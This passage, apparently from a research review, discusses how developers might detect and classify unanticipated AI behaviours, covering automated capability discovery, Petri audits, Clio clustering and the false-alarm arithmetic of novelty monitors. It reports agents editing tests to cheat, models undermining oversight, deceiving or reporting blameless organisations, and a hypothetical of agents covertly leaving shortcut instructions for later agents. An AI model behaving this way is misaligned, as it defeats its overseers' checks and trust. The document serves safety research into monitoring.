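According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4o filtered the proposals in every run, so the difference comes from what the two scientists proposed. The main text instead describes the scientist as filtering its own proposals, which would make the comparison hard to interpret. Even with the same filter, the difference measures how often GPT-4o output "Yes", which may not match how many abilities the search uncovered.

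Sonnet's run may have found far fewer new skill categories than its 46 groups suggest. Nine of the groups have labels containing the word "quantum", including quantum-inspired music, storytelling and linguistics, and these nine hold 633 families, or 22% of the total. Many of their tasks probably rely on one ability, writing plausible text about an unusual combination of subjects. A filter that checks only five neighbors can easily accept another such combination.

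These tasks are also harder to mark. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this about some of Sonnet's more imaginative proposals, and their human survey didn't include any of Sonnet's tasks. In two of the successes they print, the answer doesn't match the instructions. The instructions for the first call for a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, but the answer is about Ithkuil, a different invented language. The instructions for the second call for a language for a species called the Resonants, but the answer describes the Chromavores. Since each family contains two tasks, Lu and colleagues may have printed one task's instructions next to the other's answer. The same mix-up could explain a reported failure in which GPT-4o was told to make a cipher from color words and used animals instead.

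With GPT-4o as the scientist and the smaller Llama 3 8B as the subject model, the search accepted 1,395 families in 27 groups. The topics were similar to those in GPT-4o's own run, but Llama solved only 28% of the puzzle families. On one logic puzzle, it repeated the same two deductions until it ran out of space.

People already knew that small models can get stuck like this. Lu and colleagues still count such failures as discoveries for the GPT-4o scientist, because its training data ended before the release of the Llama version they tested. This shows that the search can find a weakness that the scientist's training data didn't describe. A developer with a hazard list would want to know whether the search can find something no person has noticed, and the result is weaker evidence for that.

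### When the models change too

Unlike ACD, which tests a fixed model, open-ended training keeps changing the model. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) built AC/DC, a system in which models and tasks develop together. It starts with at least three models that other developers fine-tuned from the same base model. In each generation, it makes new models by merging the weights of existing ones, sometimes adding random changes. It writes new tasks every few generations.

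AC/DC writes tasks much as ACD does. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, makes an existing task harder or easier, or proposes something new, depending on how many of the current models can solve it. An embedding search then finds the three most similar tasks, and a judge decides whether the proposal is new enough. Qwen2.5-72B also has to attempt its own task, which helps expose faulty questions and scoring code.

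AC/DC describes each model by a "skill vector", a list with a 1 for every task the model solves and a 0 for every task it fails. To decide which models to keep, it compares model $a$ with each model $b$ that performs better overall:

$$s(a,b) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i\, a_i (1 - b_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' entries for task $i$, and the weight $w_i$ is the share of current models that fail the task. The sum counts only tasks that $a$ solves and $b$ doesn't. The novelty score of $a$ is the average of its three lowest values of $s$, or of all of them if fewer than three models perform better.

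Suppose five tasks have equal weight and the best model solves tasks 1 to 4. A model that solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 scores 0, because the best model already solves them. A model that solves only tasks 1 and 5 scores 20, because no better model can do task 5. The search would prefer the model that solves tasks 1 and 5, even though it solves fewer tasks.

This comes closer to measuring a new ability than a distance between texts does, since rewording an answer doesn't change the score. The descriptor also grows as the scientist adds tasks. In the maze example, breaking through a wall went undetected until the designer added a number for it. Here, a model could add the missing entry by writing a task about walls, though an ability still goes undetected until some task requires it.

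One of AC/DC's filters removes tasks that no current model can solve, since they don't help to select better models. A safety monitor should keep any dangerous tasks among them, because it needs to detect the first model that solves one. Another filter removes models that produce gibberish, so that the search doesn't keep random output just because it is different. This is a practical answer to the noisy-TV problem, although it could also discard messages that only look like gibberish.

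### Did AC/DC find anything new?

The best evidence of novelty comes from a small human study. Three experts reviewed 47 tasks written by AC/DC and 49 from standard benchmarks:

| Expert rating | AC/DC tasks | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike standard benchmarks | 68.9% | 10.2% |
| Creative | 37.8% | 6.1% |

They also rated 97.8% of AC/DC's tasks as correct. These ratings compare new tasks with what existing tests cover, as a safety monitor would also need to do. The study supports the claim that models can write tests that people haven't included in benchmarks. But it didn't assess danger or check the novelty judge, which compares each task with AC/DC's own archive.

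Dai and colleagues also measured the variety of the archive from its embeddings. In one run, variety increased more and more slowly, while the judge kept accepting new tasks, including 71 at generation 45 of 50. The researchers trust the judge more because two tasks can have similar wording and different meanings. They may be right, but the judge could also have been accepting minor variations. Without human ratings of these 71 tasks, we can't tell whether the judge or the embedding measure was right. Removing the novelty filter lowered benchmark results by only about one percentage point or less, so the models' performance is also weak evidence about the filter's accuracy.

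The number of tasks discovered also depends on the setup. Replacing the scientist model with a larger one, Qwen3-235B, reduced the total from more than 1,000 to 555, mainly because the new model often ran out of space before finishing its code. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many abilities a model has, as the comparison between GPT-4o and Sonnet also suggested.

The evidence for new abilities in the models themselves is weaker. Dai and colleagues measure "coverage", the share of benchmark questions that at least one model in a group answers correctly. They also tested a simple alternative, which was to ask the three original models eight times in total. For groups of eight, the average coverage was:

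| Model family | AC/DC | Original models, eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 70.15% | 72.86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.04% | 75.48% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.80% | 79.57% |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | 60.37% | 53.63% |

The original models did slightly better than AC/DC in three of the four families, though AC/DC beat other baselines. Dai and colleagues object to the comparison with the original models because they divided the eight answers among the models arbitrarily. But they acknowledge that merging mostly recombines abilities the original models already had. AC/DC therefore shows how a search might track changing abilities, but it gives little evidence that new ones appeared.

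The search did produce some traits that nobody specified individually. One merged model answered chemistry questions that no other model in its group could, although its overall accuracy wasn't the highest. Another, when asked for an analogy, wrote it as a Python function, probably because one of its ancestors specialized in code. The merged models also seem to have become more concise, since the search cut off answers after 512 tokens (short pieces of text). When the researchers imposed a stricter length limit on mathematics and coding benchmarks, the merged models' average advantage over a single larger model grew by 4 to 6 percentage points. These traits are all harmless, but counting only correct answers would have missed how the models were changing.

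### Searching for bad behavior

While ACD and AC/DC look for abilities in general, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) presents an open-source tool that looks for bad behavior. A person writes a "seed instruction", such as a request to find out whether a model will disable a monitoring system that conflicts with its goal. An "auditor" model then invents a realistic setting, plays the users and simulates the tools, while the model under test responds. The auditor can change its approach as it goes, or rewind the conversation and try something else. Finally, a judge scores the transcript. Meridian Labs now maintains the tool, according to The Rundown AI's *Petri at a glance*.

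Anthropic tested 14 models using 111 seed instructions. Five models served as auditors, producing 555 transcripts for each model under test, and the same five scored every transcript. The tests revealed deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests.

Petri relies on people for most of its ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one that a person had described. Writing a clear puzzle, as in ACD, is much easier than inventing a believable company with documents, working tools and a reason to misbehave, so ACD's 92.2% validity rate is compatible with this finding. Searches for complex agent behavior may still depend on people to imagine the danger first.

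The judge is less restricted, because some of its 36 default scoring dimensions, such as "misaligned behavior" and "needs attention", are broad enough to cover behavior that nobody listed. Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes gave a high "misaligned behavior" score to something the instructions told them not to count, apparently because it seemed worth reporting. Adding dimensions such as "disappointing behavior" sometimes reduced this problem. A judge in a safety monitor could similarly have a dimension for anything odd, so that it wouldn't have to force the behavior into another category or ignore it.

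The most unexpected result was that models sometimes tried to report organizations that were doing nothing wrong. Anthropic already knew that models could whistleblow, or report their organization's apparent wrongdoing without being told to. After reading transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers wrote new scenarios to test what caused this, including some with no wrongdoing. In one, a company was pouring clean water into the ocean, and its documents described this as safe but also discussed keeping it quiet. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often than when it was doing real harm.

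This suggests the models were partly responding to how the story was told. Automation produced the transcripts quickly, but people noticed the pattern, proposed an explanation and designed the harmless scenarios that tested it.

The judges were only moderately reliable. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. One judge, o4-mini, tended to give the lowest or highest score and often underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges toward three OpenAI models, including itself. A developer who uses one model family for both the agents and the monitor could see the same leniency.

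To improve its summaries, Petri makes the judge quote specific passages before interpreting them. Anthropic reports that this substantially reduced invented details, but gives no numbers. The same method could help the summarizer in the office pipeline.

Invented scenarios also contain clues that they are tests. Some of Petri's messages were dated 2024, which is before the training data of many of the tested models ends. Its simulated users also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats. Anthropic suspects that awareness of being tested slightly lowered some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores for bad behavior in extreme scenarios. An alarm that reads records of ordinary training would avoid this source of error because it wouldn't need invented scenarios.

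## How can a behavior be classified when no category fits it?

In the office example, the developer knows only that the first calendar note fit no entry on the hazard list. Before anyone can test for this behavior, someone has to decide which other behaviors belong with it, name the group and work out whether the group is dangerous.

Classification research divides this work into several tasks, which people often confuse because they all deal with something outside the known categories. The table applies each task to the calendar note.

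| Task | What it needs | Possible result for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Open-set recognition | Labeled examples of the known categories | "None of these" |
| Category discovery | Labeled examples of the known categories, and a collection of unlabeled records | The note belongs with two other records, in a group without a name |
| Choosing a supplied label | A list of phrases, which can change at any time, and a model that matches text to records | "Manipulating people", if that is the closest phrase on the list |
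| Inventing a label | The records, and a model that can write | "Leaves instructions for later agents" |

Open-vocabulary classification allows any phrase as a label, not just those on a list fixed during training. It includes both choosing a supplied label and inventing one.

### Rejecting, grouping and naming

Open-set recognition assigns an input to a known category or rejects it. The survey *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (2023) represents the possible answers as $C_B \cup \{u\}$, where $C_B$ is the set of known categories and $u$ is a single class for everything unknown. A program might reject an input that is far from typical examples of every known category, or one that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

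The known categories in $C_B$ have to include ordinary work, such as scheduling and filing expenses, as well as hazards. Booking a meeting isn't a cyberattack, a weapon, manipulation or self-copying, so a program with only those four categories would reject nearly everything the office agents do. The developer also needs labeled examples of the ordinary work.

Rejection also groups everything new together, so the calendar note would get the same $u$ as a harmless new way of laying out a spreadsheet. *Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) lists this among the shortcomings that led researchers to category discovery.

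A category discovery program learns from labeled examples what separates one category from another, then uses that knowledge to group unlabeled examples. *Category Discovery* (He, Liu and Han, 2025) compares this to botanists who use specimens of known plants to sort a new collection, placing some plants in existing species and recognizing others as new. The earliest version, novel category discovery, assumes that every unlabeled example belongs to a new category, while generalized category discovery allows a mixture of known and new categories. A monitor needs the generalized version because some rejected records will show familiar behavior that the program failed to recognize.

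Both versions raise the problem of how many new categories to look for. He and colleagues found that few methods for novel category discovery estimate this number, and many assume it is known. A developer looking for unanticipated skills doesn't know it.

A system that chooses among supplied labels is easier to keep up to date. After the ExploitGym incident, a developer could add "communicates with isolated agents" to the list without retraining, but someone has to think of that label first. Some systems combine the tasks. For example, *Attribute-Evidence Learning with Multimodal Prompt for Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) uses a dictionary of category names and attributes to help group images.

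Any such program needs separate accuracy figures for known and new categories. Suppose 950 of 1,000 records show familiar behavior and 50 show something new. A program that classifies 96% of the familiar records and 20% of the new ones correctly is right 92% of the time overall, but it misclassifies 80% of the new records, which matter most. Much of the research on category discovery uses images, and there seems to be no published comparison of accuracy on known and new categories for records of AI agents, so the size of the gap in a safety monitor is not yet known.

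### From records to a named category

The most common way to find and name categories in text has six steps:

1. A language model describes each behavior in a sentence or two.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering program groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
4. A language model reads a sample from each group and writes a name and a short definition.
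5. A model or a person merges groups whose definitions overlap.
6. A person accepts, changes or rejects each new category.

The question in step 1 greatly affects the groups. If the model describes an office agent's task, the calendar note will probably end up with other expense work. If it describes who will read the agent's text and why, the note will end up with other messages to agents.

Step 3 often uses a method called k-means. The user picks a number of groups, $k$, and the program places $k$ centers among the embeddings. It assigns each record to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its records, and repeats until the groups settle. A record with embedding $x$ belongs to

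$$\text{group}(x) = \arg\min_j \|x - \mu_j\|$$

where $\mu_j$ is the center of group $j$. Every record has a nearest center, so every record gets a group, however strange it is. If $k$ is 20 and there are 20,000 records, three calendar notes would probably disappear among ordinary meetings.

Another clustering method, HDBSCAN, groups records in dense regions and marks isolated ones as noise. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses it to group the failures of language models. If a safety monitor used HDBSCAN, someone would also need to read the records marked as noise, since the first case of a new behavior would usually be among them.

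### Clio and its successors

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to conversations between people and Anthropic's Claude models. Clio starts without a list of topics. Claude summarizes the conversations, k-means groups the summaries, and Claude names the groups. Clio then arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

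Clio has found patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, it grouped conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinating abuse, and removed them. The calendar notes present a similar problem.

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's accuracy by reviewing 200 summaries and the titles of 183 groups by hand. Some of the conversations were random, and Anthropic's safety tools had picked out the others. The researchers also had Claude write about 39,000 artificial conversations on known topics, half ordinary and half concerning.

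| Check | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary is accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Group title is accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Artificial conversation ends up in the right broad category | 94% | 84% |

On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

The results for artificial conversations are weaker evidence about new categories than they might seem. Clio formed its narrow groups freely, but Tamkin and colleagues then gave it the correct broad categories and had it assign each group to one of them. The results therefore show that the summaries and groups keep most of the information about a conversation's topic, but not that Clio would have come up with a broad category that nobody supplied. Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio without the correct categories, but assessed that run only qualitatively.

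An accurate title can also be unhelpful. "Leaving notes" would accurately describe a group of calendar notes like the first one, but a reviewer couldn't tell from it why the notes matter. When reviewers rejected titles for groups of concerning conversations, the most common reason was that the title described the harm too generically.

Clio also helped Anthropic find gaps in its existing safety classifiers. For each group of conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's ratings of how concerning the conversations were with how often the classifiers flagged them. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the team found that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic already had a category for this content, so it needed to improve the classifier rather than add a category. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen risks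 after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped staff refine their safety measures, but they don't describe any new kind of harm found this way.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions and used the tool to answer them for roughly 250,000 conversations each. They first tried the questions on public chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations, which the researchers couldn't read.

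The accompanying *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to groups based on a conversation's topic, and that the original study didn't validate groups based on judgments of the model's behavior. A safety monitor would depend on such judgments.

*TraceDance* (2026) adapts the method to agents, using 20,000 sessions from Claude Code and OpenClaw. A language model describes each session's domain and task type in short phrases. K-means then sorts the domains into 20 groups and the task types into another 20, and a stronger model names the groups and checks that they make sense. However, the 28 families of undesirable behavior in *TraceDance* come from a predefined catalog rather than from clustering.

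*Taxi* (Dar, 2026) presents a company's system for sorting millions of steps in agents' runs. The system can assign a step to the nearest group, match it against a text pattern, or use a decision model, which reads the category definitions and returns a probability for each category. Dar hasn't yet tested the decision model across the full system. Taxi also doesn't yet support multi-agent systems without modification, which would limit its use for the calendar notes.

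### Three names for one habit

Suppose that over a week, three office agents each leave a calendar event advising later agents to enter the expense total and skip the receipts. A language model names each case without seeing the others:

| Title of the event | Name from the model | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| "Expense tips" | Leaving notes | Log it and move on |
| "Expense task, continued" | Persistent memory | Treat it as a useful feature |
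| "Room check" | Covert coordination | Pause training |

The agents did nearly the same thing, but the names suggest very different levels of danger. "Leaving notes" sounds harmless because it omits what the notes contain and who reads them. "Persistent memory" suggests an agent that keeps records for itself, although these agents remember nothing between episodes and are writing for others. "Covert coordination" implies that the agents mean to hide something. The title "Room check" is some evidence of that, but the titles of the other two events are accurate.

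Naming instructions can bias the names a model chooses. Clio's prompt tells Claude to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behavior, which helps it find real harms. Anthropic warns that the names can also "assume the worst", such as by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". *TraceDance* gives each behavior family a full name for the undesirable behavior and a short name for the ability under test. A reviewer who saw only the short names might well be less worried.

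A vote can't settle the matter here, because each name has one vote. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' failures, offers a better approach. A language model compares failures in pairs and judges whether they share a mechanism, which helps to form a group $R$. The program then collects the most similar failures outside the group, called the boundary $B$. It accepts a description $c$ only if the description covers every case in the group and none in the boundary:

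$$c(r) = 1 \text{ for all } r \in R, \qquad c(r) = 0 \text{ for all } r \in B$$

Otherwise the group stays unresolved.

For the calendar notes, the boundary could include the nearest neighbors from the original pipeline, which were an agenda, a reminder to a manager and a comment for a colleague. It could also include a note an agent writes for itself and reads later in the same episode.

| Proposed name | Covers all three notes? | Excludes the boundary? |
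|---|---|---|
| Leaving notes | Yes | No, the reminder and the comment are also notes |
| Persistent memory | No, the notes are for other agents | No, it could describe an agent's note to itself |
| Covert coordination | No, two of the notes have honest titles | Yes |
| Leaving task instructions for later agents | Yes | Yes |

The last of these names passes, and a reviewer can check it against the log without guessing at a motive. It also covers notes that may do no harm, such as another agent's honest advice about which form to use for travel. The developer could record the harm of each case separately, or split the category if advice about cheating needs its own test.

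### When names and categories go wrong

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, and found separate clusters for changing the tests, writing code for special cases, and storing information to fool the evaluation. A single category called "cheating" would have been accurate but too broad, because a developer needs to know about each method to write a test for it.

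*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of failures in teams of language models, asks a model to describe each failure without giving it a list of likely causes. It also has a rule against empty names, which requires replacing a vague label such as "verification" with something observable, such as "moved without confirming layout".

A category's name can also be too specific to the first case. "Writing expense advice in the calendar" would not cover an agent that put the same advice in a shared document. Written criteria help avoid this problem. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment banking work, a model writes free-form descriptions of errors, and people help turn them into categories with rules for what to include and exclude. The office category could include any text that outlasts an episode and tells another agent how to do a task, but exclude text written for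 people and handover notes that the developer asked for.

Splitting one behavior among several names can hide how common it is. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (2026) decides which new skills to write by grouping agents' failures, and drops groups with fewer than three cases. Under that rule, the three calendar notes would be dropped if each had its own category, but kept if they shared one. The developer should therefore merge duplicate names before applying any minimum size. The old names can be kept as synonyms, so that a search for "persistent memory" still finds the notes.

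A minimum group size can hide a rare danger even after merging. Clio normally drops small groups to protect privacy, but Tamkin and colleagues turned this rule off when they used Clio for safety. They still warn that Clio isn't suited to finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

A model that has to choose a category will put a new behavior in an existing one, even if none fits. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude toward running, and it might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because reading is stationary. If the question asks for a problem in every conversation, the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong.

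Anthropic addresses this by offering an answer such as "nothing notable" or "n/a". Dar combines a "none of these" option with a minimum level of confidence. Suppose a decision model gives the first calendar note a probability of 0.4 for manipulating people, 0.3 for "none of these" and less for everything else. If the model has to choose the most probable option, it classifies the note as manipulation. If it needs a probability of at least 0.7 to assign a category, it leaves the note unassigned, and a person can review it.

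A monitor should have separate answers for "nothing notable" and "none of these". Otherwise, ordinary meetings and strange new behaviors would get the same label. The developer should also track how often the model answers "none of these". A rising share could mean that the categories no longer match what the agents do. If the model never gives this answer, it may be forcing behaviors into categories that don't fit.

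Anthropic acknowledges that two runs of its tool on the same data will produce different groups, partly because Claude may describe the same behavior differently each time. If a group named "leaving notes" one week is named "agent messaging" the next, a reviewer might think that one behavior stopped and another began.

The developer can repeat the process and compare the results. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) has a language model reword the clustering prompt several times, groups the failures separately with each version, and merges the results. Rewording the prompt is a stronger check than repeating it unchanged.

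Measuring how often two behaviors land in the same group across runs also helps distinguish unstable names from unstable groups. If the three calendar notes share a group in nine runs out of ten, but the group's name keeps changing, the developer only needs to pick a name. If they share a group in five runs, the boundary is unclear and a person should read the original records. Agreement across runs doesn't prove that a category is right, because the models may make the same mistake in every run.

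Once a person has accepted a set of categories, the developer can freeze it in numbered versions, as with the reference archive. Taxi does this and sorts new steps by the existing definitions until someone publishes a new version. Dar warns that old categories can distort new data, so the developer should also cluster the data afresh from time to time and check which groups have no counterpart in the frozen version.

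### When a cluster should join the hazard list

OpenAI has criteria for tracking a capability, but there seems to be no published rule for when a newly found cluster should become a hazard category. It seems reasonable to require that the behavior recurs, reviewers agree on what counts as a case, someone can state how it could cause harm, and someone can write a test for it.

**It recurs.** If thirty calendar notes all copy the first, the behavior spreads easily, but if three agents with separate calendars each invent it, training probably tends to produce it. Either is a reason to give the behavior an entry, though a test for spreading has to include more than one agent. A behavior that causes serious harm shouldn't need to recur to get an entry.

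**Reviewers agree.** Two reviewers can apply the written definition to the same records without seeing each other's answers. Suppose each places 20 of 40 records in the category and they agree on 36. They would agree on half by chance, so a common measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.8$$

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The records should include plenty of boundary cases, since nobody will confuse a calendar note with a budget. If agreement is low, the definition needs more work before the category goes on the list.

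**Someone can state a path to harm.** For the calendar notes, training could reward agents for sharing shortcuts in the expense task, and they might then share ways around safety checks. Reviewers don't have to think this path is likely, but each step should be specific enough to investigate. If nobody can describe such a path, the developer can keep the category in a log of harmless behavior and reconsider it when the agents gain new tools or permissions.

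**Someone can write a test for the behavior.** Two agents could do the expense task one after the other, with a shared calendar and a known weakness in the checker. The test would record whether the first agent leaves advice and whether the second follows it. In a control run, the second agent would start with an empty calendar, to show whether it skips the receipts without the advice. *TraceDance* reports results from 87 benchmarks, each built from the catalog's specification of a single behavior, which suggests that such tests can be produced in large numbers. Its pass rates measure how models respond to those tests, not how often the behaviors occur in ordinary use.

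A cluster that meets the other conditions but has no test could go on the list provisionally, much like OpenAI's research categories. The ExploitGym message boards might have qualified for provisional listing before the attack on Hugging Face, because researchers already knew of similar boards.

A new entry can also make an existing monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope's clusters to the prompts of monitors that looked for cheating on ImpossibleBench. GPT-4o-mini improved slightly. Its chance of rating a cheating run as more suspicious than an honest one rose from about 62% to 68%. For GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model that reasoned at length, the same figure fell from about 97% to 93%. With false alarms held to 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating runs it caught fell from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the stronger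 model focus too narrowly on those forms of cheating. Before deploying a monitor with examples of the calendar notes in its prompt, the developer should therefore check that it still detects the hazards it caught without them.

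## How many flags would be false alarms?

Nearly all of the flags would probably be false alarms. Developers build open-ended systems to keep producing new behavior, and most new behavior is harmless, so a novelty alarm will mostly flag harmless behavior. In the search by Lu and colleagues, about 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter after 5,000 rounds. If an alarm flagged 20% of 10,000 behaviors and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 2,000 flags, the review would take about 330 hours. If five of the 10,000 behaviors were dangerous and the alarm caught all five, one flag in 400 would be real.

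The true rate could be lower, because that filter screened tasks that a model had written to be new, while agents in training often repeat themselves. It could also be higher if the agents produce a lot of random output, which a distance measure can score as new every time.

### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Three rates describe how well an alarm works:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless behaviors that it flags.
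- Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of dangerous behaviors that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are dangerous.

Precision depends on the other two rates and on how common danger is. If a share $b$ of all behaviors is dangerous, the sensitivity is $s$ and the false-positive rate is $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose a hypothetical detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% screens 10,000 behaviors, five of them dangerous. On average, it flags 4.5 of the dangerous behaviors and about 200 of the 9,995 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 2.2%, meaning that about 98% of its roughly 204 flags are false alarms.

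Reviewing the flags may still be worthwhile, since 204 flags at ten minutes each would take only 34 hours and turn up four or five dangerous skills. But a million behaviors would produce more than 20,000 flags and 3,400 hours of work, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments alone.

A second judge can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it reads only the flagged behaviors, keeps 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly keeps 10% of the harmless ones. About four dangerous behaviors and 20 harmless ones remain, so precision rises to about 17%. Overall sensitivity falls to 81%, because both stages must now flag a dangerous behavior for it to be caught.

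The calculation assumes that the detector's and the judge's errors are independent. They may not be, since an embedding model and a language model may both flag the same harmless but unusual spreadsheet layout. If the judge keeps half of the detector's false alarms instead of a tenth, 100 remain and precision falls to about 4%.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belongs to an attack. A detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of about 67%. If its sensitivity drops to 70%, precision falls only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless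 record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect sensitivity.

The false-positive rate therefore affects precision much more than sensitivity does. Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and still catch more than half of the attacks. He also expected that if precision was low, the security officer would learn to ignore every alarm, even when there was time to investigate them all. He noted that security people already knew the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during the day, when the staff are used to false alarms.

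His base rate was an assumption, and so is the rate of five in 10,000 used here. Nobody has measured how often open-ended training produces dangerous unmatched behaviors. If 50 in 10,000 behaviors were dangerous, the hypothetical detector's precision would be about 18%, and if only one were, it would be under 0.5%. For half its flags to be real at five in 10,000, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.045%, which means wrongly flagging one in 2,200 harmless behaviors.

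### How far real detectors are from that target

Without published results from such an alarm, the nearest evidence comes from detectors designed for other purposes. Several are meant to flag "out of distribution" text, which is text unlike their training data.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) uses this approach to tell human writing from machine writing. With the threshold set for 95% sensitivity, the method had a false-positive rate of 8.9% on one benchmark. A different version had a rate of 12.0% on unfamiliar subjects and 30.9% on text from unfamiliar language models. The 30.9% figure may be the most relevant to agents in open-ended training, because they change constantly.

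Papers use "false positive" in different ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an average "false-positive rate" of 66.5% across a range of image classifiers, meaning the share of unfamiliar images that a classifier mistook for familiar ones. For a novelty alarm, these are misses. The thresholds accepted 95% of familiar images, so an alarm using them would have had a false-alarm rate of 5% and caught only about a third of unfamiliar images.

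The study closest to testing a safety alarm is by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a harm classifier on a restricted set of conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of bad behavior excluded from that set, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The classifier caught 90.8% of familiar harms but, on average, only 38.8% of unfamiliar ones.

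Feng and colleagues then added two novelty signals. One measures how surprising a conversation's words are to a language model trained on safe conversations. The other measures how far the classifier's internal activity lies from its usual pattern on safe conversations. With both, average sensitivity to unfamiliar harms rose to 45.7% under the same threshold rule. This is evidence that novelty signals can help a safety monitor, and in one model family a small classifier with such signals matched or beat one 20 times its size without them. But the 1% false-alarm rate applies only to familiar kinds of harmless conversations. An open-ended system produces many unfamiliar harmless behaviors, and a novelty signal is most likely to flag those.

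Detectors that read agent records have higher false-positive rates. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) contains 31,264 runs in which OpenClaw agents used tools to complete set tasks. A language model labeled runs that contained a process error, such as ignoring an error message or changing something before resolving an ambiguity. In the test set, 14.8% of runs had this label. GPT-5.4, with no special training, caught 81.3% of them but flagged 41.6% of all runs, so only 29% of its flags were right. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, caught the same share after training on labeled runs, and 66% of its flags were right.

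The 66% precision depends on errors being common. The table shows how these detectors would perform on 10,000 behaviors, five of them dangerous, if their sensitivity and false-positive rates stayed the same. The false-positive rates for *OpenClawBench* follow from its published figures.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, classifier with novelty signals | 46% | 1% | 102 | 2.2% |
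| Liu and colleagues, trained Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 7% | 730 | 0.6% |
| *Human Texts Are Outliers*, unfamiliar models | 95% | 31% | 3,093 | 0.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without training | 81% | 35% | 3,474 | 0.1% |

These rates would not carry over exactly, because none of the detectors was used to find dangerous new skills. But even the lowest false-positive rate in the table would have to be more than 40 times lower for half of that detector's flags to be real.

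Results on balanced test sets don't show how many flags would be false alarms in practice. *Trajectory Guard* (2026), a small model that checks agents' actions, had an average F1 of 0.92 and an average recall of 0.91 on artificial data with equal numbers of normal and faulty runs, which implies a false-positive rate of around 7%. On two outside benchmarks made up mostly of faulty runs, the paper reports only recall, which developers can't use to estimate the number of false alarms. It justifies this choice on the grounds that misses are the greater risk.

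The human labels used to check these detectors are also uncertain. When two people independently labeled 300 of the *OpenClawBench* runs, they disagreed on whether 22 contained an error, and the final labels marked only 25 as faulty. Reviewers of a safety alarm might likewise disagree about which flags were false alarms.

Clear definitions helped the models a great deal. When Liu and colleagues expanded GPT-5.4's prompt with a guide to the five types of error, its F1 against the human labels rose from 0.286 to 0.557. Nobody can write such a guide in advance for an unanticipated skill category.

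### Three novel solutions out of 252

In *Beyond Final Scores*, a study of research agents by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), people checked a judge's novelty labels. The researchers gave seven frontier models 36 technical tasks, such as speeding up a database or fine-tuning a model. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept the best attempt, which gave 252 solutions. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read the code changes, the edit history and the agent's journal, then put each solution in one of eight categories, including "novel approach".

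The judge was instructed to treat calling ordinary work novel as a worse error than overlooking something novel, and to choose an ordinary category when in doubt. The instructions included an example of almost every category but none of a novel approach, in case the judge started looking for solutions that resembled the example. Li and colleagues then reviewed every solution the judge had called novel and kept the label for only three.

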